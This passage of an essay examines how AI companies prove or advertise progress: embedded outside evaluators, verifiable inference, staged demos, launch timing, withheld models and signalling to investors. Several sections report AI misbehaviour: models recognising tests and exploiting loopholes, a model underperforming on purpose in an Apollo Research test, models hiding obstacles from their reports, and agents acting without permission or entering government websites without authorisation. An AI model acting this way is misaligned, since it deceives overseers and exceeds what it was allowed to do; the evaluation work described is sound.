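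The file doesn't show the cost either. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. To turn this into a cost, rivals would need to know how much computing power each agent used. A result that cost $100,000 would suggest that OpenAI could soon produce many more, while one that cost $100 million might be a rare showpiece.

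The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 95 per cent. Lean rejects the failures automatically, so the company can find a correct proof without much human effort. This is a real ability and useful in mathematics, but it would be far less useful in a job where nobody can easily tell good work from bad.

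Companies also choose which results to announce. If a company's model tries 200 open problems and solves 3 per cent of them, the public hears about the six proofs but not the 194 failures. Outsiders can avoid this bias by choosing a list of problems in advance. In December 2026 djbinder, a writer on the website LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is strong evidence of fast progress in the field, though it doesn't show the success rate of any one company's model.

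### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also show its private evidence to a few outsiders who agree to keep the details secret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done this kind of work for several years. When it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office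 space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first major result came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

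Even evaluators with inside access found it hard to measure AI progress precisely. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

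Readers also have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Like a firm in Gill's model, the company was worried about spillover. But in that model the leader must prove its result to the follower directly, so it can't show the evidence to a third party and redact it for everyone else.

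METR's access still revealed something that a public benchmark could not have shown. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was consistent with this estimate, but it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

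METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot programme as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

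- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models.
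- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.
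- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let METR sample versions of the model from different points in the run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models as they train. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

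These assessments are mainly about whether OpenAI's models behave well and whether its monitoring works. They may tell the public a good deal about safety, but they are unlikely to show rivals how far ahead OpenAI is. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which are the systems that would reveal private progress. Its full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee.

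If an evaluator works with several rivals, their secrets could leak through it. METR (2026) discusses unreleased models only by codename and limits the information to researchers working directly on them. It still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But another group can't repeat a test on a model that only METR may use.

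### Proving which model answered

Someone who tests a model over the internet normally can't be sure which model is answering, but cryptography offers a way to check. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that would not match any other model. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Zero-knowledge proofs do this without revealing the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verifying AI, points out that an auditor could use such proofs to tell whether the model now running is the one that outside evaluators tested.

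The computation needed for verifiable inference has fallen sharply. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for everyday use, but a company might accept it for an important test.

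The company could also prove only a sample of its answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the company secretly uses a different model, or a human expert, for 50 of them. It publishes all 500 answers, then an outsider picks 40 at random and asks for proofs. The chance that all 40 came from the claimed model is under 2 per cent. Even if proving an answer cost 95 times as much as producing it, proving those 40 would cost less than eight times as much as answering all 500.

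Some methods require less computation than full proofs but give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate calculations, which shows whether somebody has altered the model. The checker needs a copy of the model for comparison, so this method suits downloadable models better than secret ones. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also judge that full proofs require too much computation to be practical for large models, and propose proofs that require less.

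Such a proof would have exposed a company that tested one model and released another, as Meta did with Llama 4. It would not have shown that Meta tried 27 versions first, or whether o3 had trained on similar problems. To address those doubts, an outside examiner would have to write new questions after the company had committed to a model, and allow only one attempt.

### Models that recognise a test

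Even a well-designed test may not show how a model performs in ordinary use, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common, and that models also exploit loopholes in tests. As a result, testers could miss dangerous abilities.

A model may even do badly on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of multiplication problems. It got 99 per cent right, but only 34 per cent after reading a document that said developers would remove its mathematical abilities if it scored above 50 per cent. A tester who saw only the second result would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

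Claims of weakness are harder to check than claims of strength, because a model that recognises a test can hide an ability, but it can't produce a valid proof of an open problem unless it can find one. A leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would struggle to prove that its best model was no better than theirs, even if it let them test the model. High scores are less trustworthy when the model can reach them through a loophole, for example by finding the answers in a file that the testers forgot to remove.

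In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outsiders need access to more than the finished model, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators inside a company can also read records of the model doing ordinary work for employees, when it has less reason to suspect a test.

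## AI company announcements: demos, previews and launch timing

AI companies choose when and how to announce a result, and how much of it others can check. An announcement can inform people about what a model can do, deter rivals, advertise a product, or draw attention away from a rival's news. It can serve all of these purposes at once, but each would lead a company to act a little differently. A company that mainly wants to inform will publish when the result is ready and include details that others can check. A company that wants to deter rivals has to announce before they invest heavily. An announcement meant as advertising normally comes with a product to buy. A company that wants to draw attention away from a rival's news will choose its date based on when the rival plans to announce.

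### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini, its rival to OpenAI's GPT-4, with a video in which the model seemed to watch a person drawing a duck and comment aloud on each new line. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google then admitted that its staff had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage, not voice or video.

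In one scene of Google's video, a person silently makes hand gestures and the model identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. Google's accompanying blog post showed that the model had received three photographs together, with a typed hint that the person was playing a game. Recognising a game from three photographs and a hint is much easier than following a moving scene and deciding when to speak.

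Google had disclosed some of this from the start. In a note under the video, quoted in TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits*, Google said it had reduced the delay before the model's answers, and the blog post explained the prompts. Robison (2023) reports in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. That defence covers the individual answers but not the appearance of a live conversation, which was what had impressed people.

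The video also advertised Gemini Ultra, the strongest version of Gemini, which Google did not plan to release until the following year. Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks, but in the meantime users of Google's chatbot got Gemini Pro, which Robison considered roughly as good as the older GPT-3.5. Google did release Ultra in February 2024, so this was a preannouncement but not vaporware.

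### How demos have changed

Companies soon began to advertise that they had not edited their demos. In May 2024 Google showed a video of Project Astra, a prototype assistant, and said it had filmed each of the video's two parts in a single take, in real time. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice live on stage, and the model briefly mistook a presenter's face for a wooden surface.

A single take rules out editing, but a company can still film many takes and show only the best. This problem was more obvious with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In March 2024 OpenAI published *Air Head*, a short film that the Canadian group shy kids had made with Sora. One of the filmmakers, Patrick Cederberg, later told the visual effects magazine fxguide that they had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as they used and had edited the results by hand. The film showed what skilled people could make with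 Sora, but gave little indication of what a customer would get from one prompt.

By 2026 a benchmark score could promote a model that the public could not yet use, as the Gemini video had. In October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a widely used index, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that readers could not use it and might have to wait weeks. An early announcement can also overshadow a company's own products. This one came only two weeks after Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, and Mowshowitz thought it had largely invalidated his review of that model.

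### Sora, GPT-4o and Google's events

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could work with much longer documents than earlier models. A few hours later, OpenAI published its first Sora videos, which got much more attention. OpenAI gave access only to selected testers and artists and did not release Sora to the public until December.

A preview is well suited to upstaging a rival because a company can post finished videos at an hour's notice, while releasing a product requires enough computers to serve customers. Still, there is no public evidence that OpenAI chose the day because of Google. If OpenAI meant the preview to deter Google, it failed, because Google announced its own video generator, Veo, three months later.

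The evidence about GPT-4o's launch timing is much better. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, whose date Google had published weeks earlier. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before the conference and take attention away from Google. It also reported that staff had only nine days for safety tests that were more extensive than planned. Text and image features were available immediately, but most paying users did not get the new voice mode that OpenAI had shown on stage until September.

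The best evidence that a company deliberately upstaged a rival would be internal schedules and messages showing that it knew the rival's date and moved its own launch because of it. Without those, shortened tests or an unfinished product can suggest the same thing, if the company had little other reason to accept them. The GPT-4o launch meets almost all of these criteria, although no published schedule shows that OpenAI moved the date. A company with five major launches a year on random working days would have only about a 2 per cent chance of launching on the day before a particular conference.

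### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both scored 35 out of 42, solving the same five of the six problems. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July and Google on Monday 21 July.

The two companies disagreed about whether OpenAI should have waited. Willison quotes both sides in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the organisers' original request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said his team had waited until after the award ceremony, as a board member had asked, and that nobody had asked for a later date.

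Both accounts may be true, because Google took part officially and OpenAI did not. The organisers had invited OpenAI to enter a version of the contest that used the proof checker Lean, but it declined. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* says that official participants had to wait after the students' results came out, though people disagreed about whether the wait was a week or ten days.

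The exact time of OpenAI's announcement is also in dispute. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* cites a coordinator who said OpenAI posted before the closing ceremony ended. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* places the post after the ceremony but before the party. Either way, OpenAI knew other companies were involved and announced before any of them. That doesn't prove it was trying to upstage Google, since its answers had been marked and it had no official certificate to wait for.

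Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google held back its result until the organisers had certified it. Waiting made Google's claim stronger but gave OpenAI two days of headlines. Suppose that the first announcement is worth 10 to a company, the second is worth 4, and certification adds 3 to either. Announcing at once brings 10. Waiting brings 13 if the rival also waits and 7 if it doesn't, so waiting is better only if the rival is more likely than not to wait. An agreed date helps by making companies more confident that the others will wait, but it does little to restrain a company that never agreed to it. OpenAI's post reportedly led Google to bring its own announcement forward, while a smaller company, Harmonic, kept to the planned date of 28 July.

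### Two launches in an hour

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*, noted that OpenAI released two models about an hour later. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*, described OpenAI's release as a counter to Anthropic's.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for near-simultaneous launches than it sounds. If two companies each make 20 newsworthy announcements a year, on random days out of 250 working days, they should announce something on the same day 20 × 20 / 250 = 1.6 times a year. If both publish at random times within the same four hours, 44 per cent of these announcements will be less than an hour apart, or about 0.7 a year. Five such companies make ten pairs, so about seven near-simultaneous launches a year would happen by chance. Companies also avoid Fridays and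 holidays, which raises the number. Two other developers had released models the day before, apparently without arousing suspicion.

OpenAI had its own reasons for launching around then. Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI often follows a flagship model with cheaper versions, and its flagship GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month. It may also have wanted to release the cheaper models before its annual developer conference, which was a week away.

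A reaction is more likely to show in prices, because a company can change a price list in an hour but can't build a model that fast. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Opus 5.5. (A token is a word or part of a word.) But it also cost half as much as OpenAI's previous Sol model, and OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient computing. A draft price list from the week before would show whether Anthropic's launch changed the price. Without one, the case for upstaging is weak. Nolan's account of their price war shows that the two companies were clearly competing for the same customers, and both launches look mostly like advertising.

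### Who proved it first

Mathematicians usually give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever publishes it first, so a near-tie matters more to them than to software buyers. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says Anthropic released its own paper afterwards. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reported that the companies had reached the result independently.

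According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic waited while it had the lead and published soon after losing it. This timing would make sense even if Anthropic didn't want to upstage anyone. Before OpenAI published, Anthropic may have wanted time to check the proof and write it up. Once the theorem was public, Anthropic had little reason to keep its result secret, and each day of delay would have made it harder for others to believe that it hadn't used OpenAI's paper.

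OpenAI's announcement gave readers substantial help in checking the result. It came with a Lean proof, though of a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. OpenAI also arranged for three outside experts, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study the result.

The order was reversed a month later, when Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs give different lower bounds on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)), which is weaker. OpenAI would probably have matched Anthropic's bound if it had copied the proof, so the weaker bound is modest evidence that OpenAI's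 proof was independent.

The companies may have had similarly capable models working on the same famous problems, or OpenAI may have had a finished proof ready and released it when it saw Anthropic's. One company's news may also have helped the other's model finish, since knowing that a statement is true saves the effort of trying to disprove it. In the past, a full proof that appeared within hours of such news was almost certainly independent, because nobody could have written one so quickly. That inference is much less safe now that AI models can do weeks of mathematical work in a day.

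A company that found a proof could publish a cryptographic commitment to it the same day. This would let the company establish priority later without revealing the proof at the time. Scientists once used anagrams for the same purpose. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and explained it two years later.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and people are arguing about where the idea came from. A commitment can't settle that, because it records when somebody had a proof, not the origin of the idea. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) notes both the human research that came before the solution and the controversy that followed.

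Tristan Buckmaster says word of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge led OpenAI to the method, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because somebody at OpenAI could have heard that Buckmaster thought a certain approach was promising without seeing the work. Even a vague tip about where to look could have saved a lot of time in a search that used about 10,000 AI agents. OpenAI's records could show when and why its team chose the approach. Evidence that it did so before any rumour reached the company would support OpenAI's account.

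On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, produced with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI's solution shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it, whereas theirs needs no outside force. Their result makes it more credible that they had valuable ideas in September, but it can't show whether OpenAI used those ideas.

### GPT-2 and the charge of marketing

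A company can also draw attention to a model by refusing to release it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing it.

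OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72, so holding back the full model made little difference by then. Two Brown University graduates had built a copy in August with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

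In hindsight, GPT-2 was not dangerous enough to justify the alarm, though OpenAI was right that machines would soon write convincing text cheaply. The company may still have been sincere. It described the staged release as an experiment and published the full model once the evidence looked reassuring.

Refusing to release a model is a poor signal of its strength, because withholding a weak model costs a company less than withholding a strong one. Suppose that a reputation for having a dangerously capable model is worth 3 units. Keeping a strong model off the market for a few months costs 8 units in lost sales, while keeping a mediocre one off the market costs 1. Only the company with the mediocre model gains by withholding it. A credible signal of strength would have to cost less for a company with a strong model, so outsiders should look for other evidence before believing that a withheld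 model is powerful.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not make the model generally available. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

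Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's announcement fear-based marketing. He was a competitor, and OpenAI had faced the same accusation over GPT-2, but the suspicion was reasonable. Anthropic said its model had found thousands of serious flaws, but it could describe very few of them because publishing the rest before they were fixed would have helped attackers. It published cryptographic commitments for some of the undisclosed flaws so that people could later check it had known about them.

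Outside testers found that the ability was real but had limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed it. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

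Software maintainers had mixed experiences with the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it had found in the Firefox browser. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received a report of five supposed vulnerabilities, but his team confirmed only one, which was minor. He concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. Curl had already been tested many times with other tools, so there may have been fewer flaws left to find.

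The security company AISLE tested whether other models could find the same flaws. Small, cheap models spotted several of Anthropic's showcase examples when AISLE gave them the relevant piece of code. This suggests that Anthropic's lead was narrower than the announcement implied, although AISLE sells a competing service and its test was much easier than searching a whole program. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and the AI Security Institute found it about as capable as Mythos Preview at these tasks.

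The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, and the partners had a practical use for the extra time. It also partly supports Altman, since limited access brought Anthropic much publicity and some very large customers. Anthropic has kept some restrictions on its later models. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that in October the company announced an expanded programme that lets security professionals who pass its checks use Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

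### The model OpenAI did not release

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking for permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

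News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release the model. Zeff's word, "scrapping", has proved the most accurate, because OpenAI moved on to a successor.

An admission that a model deceives its users could put customers off, so it is easier to believe than a boast. OpenAI also had plenty of reason for caution, as it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. 梁 cites some analysts who considered the decision commercially shrewd, because a serious accident could have brought lawsuits, penalties and a lasting loss of trust.

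The timing suited OpenAI too. It made the announcement the day before its developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives, when a reputation for caution would have been useful. But people expected a new flagship at the conference, so OpenAI would have had to explain why there wasn't one anyway. OpenAI could also say that it had a more capable model without letting anyone test it. Outsiders could try GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI launched at the conference at a fifth of Astra's price and described as nearly as good at coding and using a computer.

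The withheld model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and provides a partial check on OpenAI's stated reasons. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful. In OpenAI's own tests, it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the company's last released flagship. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had therefore made progress on unauthorised actions, but it released the new model with some of the same kind of dishonesty it had cited as a reason for holding back the withheld model.

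## Who the message is for: investors, customers, recruits and regulators

When a company announces progress in AI, its investors, customers, job applicants, regulators and rivals all hear the same words. If they believe it has a large lead, investors will pay more for its shares, customers will sign longer contracts, and good researchers will want to work there. But regulators may supervise it more closely, and rivals may spend more to catch up. A boast that looks meant to scare rivals may really be meant to raise money, with the rivals' reaction as an unwelcome side effect.

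AI researchers recognise these conflicting pressures. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and asked, among other things, whether companies would release models that could do AI research. In 12 interviews, the researchers mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep such models private, and in 10 they mentioned financial pressure as a reason to release them. A startup founder said that the leading companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to manage investors' expectations. Some interviewees also mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are a rough guide at best.

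### How a second audience changes what a speaker says

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and makes cheap-talk claims to two audiences. Each audience then chooses between two actions, and the speaker cares about both choices.

In private, an audience can believe the speaker only if he would not gain by lying to it, whatever the truth is. In public, he has to tell both audiences the same thing, so what matters is his total gain from lying across the two. He may tell the truth even when he would gain by lying to one audience, because he would lose more with the other.

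Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that talks to investors and to a rival that might enter its market. Suppose the firm would be honest with investors in private but would always tell the rival to stay away. If investors matter more to the firm, it tells the truth in public and the rival learns something too, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. If the rival matters more, the firm's public statements become worthless to investors as well, which they call subversion.

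Two audiences can also keep a speaker honest when neither could do so alone. Suppose a firm wants a high rating from the agencies that grade its bonds and low wage demands from its union. In private, it would always claim high profits to the agencies and low profits to the union, so neither would believe it. If it addresses both in public, its incentives to overstate and understate profits may offset each other.

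In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private is also honest in public. This result depends on there being only two possible truths. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) allowed three and found cases where private talk is informative but public talk is not. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reported a laboratory experiment with clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what the speaker communicates to the first.

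### When a claim of a large lead is believable

Suppose that a company's lead is either large or small, and only the company knows which. If investors believe the lead is large, they provide capital. This capital is worth 10 to a company with a large lead and 6 to a company with a small one, which has fewer good projects to spend it on. But regulators and rivals also hear the company's claim that its lead is large, and their reaction costs the company the same amount whether or not the claim is true. The table gives the company's net gain if everyone believes its lead is large.

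| Cost of the reaction | Gain if the lead is large | Gain if the lead is small | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | Both kinds of company claim a large lead, so nobody believes them |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | Each tells the truth |
| 12 | −2 | −6 | Neither claims a large lead |

Honest claims are possible only if the reaction from regulators and rivals costs the company between 6 and 10. Within that range, a company with a large lead benefits when regulators and rivals hear its claim too. If only investors heard it, a company with a small lead would make the same claim, and investors would ignore both.

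Regulators and rivals make a company's claim of a large lead more credible only if believing it would lead them to do something the company dislikes. Suppose instead that rivals would give up if they believed the claim, and that this would be worth 3 to the company whether its lead was large or small. Being believed would then be worth 13 to a company with a large lead and 9 to one with a small lead. Both would make the claim, so nobody would believe it. A company that hopes to deter its rivals therefore needs proof or a costly signal more than a company that fears provoking them does.

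A company may also prefer to say nothing even when an honest claim would work. Suppose a reaction from regulators and rivals costs a company 8, and everyone thinks a large lead is 50 per cent likely. Investors provide the capital if they think it at least 40 per cent likely, while regulators and rivals react only at 60 per cent. If every company stays silent, each gets the capital without the reaction. This is worth 10 to a company with a large lead and 6 to one without, compared with 2 and nothing if they all tell the truth. Neither kind of company would speak even if it could prove its position perfectly and for free.

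Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If he tells them who will get it, the one passed over leaves, but if he keeps them guessing, both may stay.

### Giving away knowledge to raise money

A company can make its claims more believable by showing investors some of its technology. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), in *Innovation and Communication*, consider a firm that must sell new shares to pay for a promising project. If investors don't know how good the project is, the firm has to sell its shares for less than they are worth, but it can't explain the project to investors without also explaining it to competitors. In the full version of the paper, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), the firm is in a research race, where anything it reveals helps its rivals and makes its remaining private knowledge less valuable.

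In an example with invented numbers, a firm will be worth 100 after raising 20 from new investors. If investors know this, they take a fifth of the shares and the original owners keep a stake worth 80. If investors think the firm will be worth only 50, they ask for two fifths and the owners' stake is worth 60. The owners would therefore accept a loss of up to 20 in the firm's value to convince investors that it is worth more. If disclosure helps rivals enough to reduce the firm's value to 90, the owners keep 70 and are better off disclosing. If the value falls to 75, they keep 55 and would have done better to sell the shares cheaply.

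If the firm needed to raise just 5, disclosure would be worthwhile only if it reduced the firm's value by less than 5. A company that depends on outside money will therefore tend to reveal more than an equally advanced one that can fund research from its own profits.

In Gill's model, a leader publishes a result to make the follower quit. A leader may also publish the same kind of result to reach investors, customers, recruits or regulators, even if it would much rather the follower never saw it. The follower can't tell the leader's motive from the paper, but it can check whether the leader was about to raise money, which would suggest the paper was meant for investors.

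The leader could instead show its results to a few large investors who promise to keep them secret. Rivals may still learn something from the share price, and investors' enthusiasm can encourage them even if they never see the technical details. *How Firms' Simultaneous Release of Information Affects Market Feedback* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study that found competitors were more likely to invest in similar technologies when the market's reaction to a firm's news was more informative.

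### What the law adds

Under American securities law, a company that misleads investors about something important to them may face lawsuits from shareholders and penalties from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets. In the example above, when the reaction costs only 4, a company with a small lead would gain 2 if people believed its false claim. A legal penalty averaging more than 2 per liar would stop it from lying and make the honest leader's claim believable. If the SEC or shareholders catch one liar in ten, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 20.

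These laws protect investors, not rivals, but they make it riskier to bluff rivals in public because investors hear the bluff too. They also limit understating progress. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had denied being in merger talks, saying the denial had led them to sell their shares too cheaply. The Supreme Court held that such a denial could be unlawful, but noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. A company that wants to hide a lead is therefore much safer saying "no comment" than claiming to be behind.

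Courts mostly exempt vague boasting, which they call puffery, from fraud claims because they reason that no sensible investor would rely on it. "We are a world leader in AI" is probably puffery, whereas a false test score could be fraud. The law also gives many forecasts some protection if the company labels them as forecasts and warns what could go wrong. Specific claims about the present usually deserve more weight than slogans or predictions because they are the riskiest to fake. The puffery exemption also gives cautious companies a reason to stay vague.

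### "AI washing"

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI. The SEC brought its first two cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, over misleading statements about their use of AI. CFO Brew's *SEC cracks down on AI washing* (2024) reports that the firms agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000, respectively, without admitting or denying the charges.

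Later cases also targeted individuals. Seward & Kissel (2024) describes one in which a chief executive agreed to pay more than $460,000 and accept a five-year ban from the securities industry, and a board member agreed to pay $60,000. In April 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when overseas workers did so by hand.

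A fine of $225,000 would hardly trouble a company that raises billions, but a ban or a criminal charge might well worry its chief executive. These cases were also fairly simple, because investigators could find out whether a firm used AI as it claimed. It is harder to prove that a company lied about being ahead, because the company can usually find some measure on which it leads. StoneTurn's *Next generation compliance preparing for continued SEC AI washing enforcement* still lists unfounded claims of competitive advantage among the usual kinds of AI misstatement.

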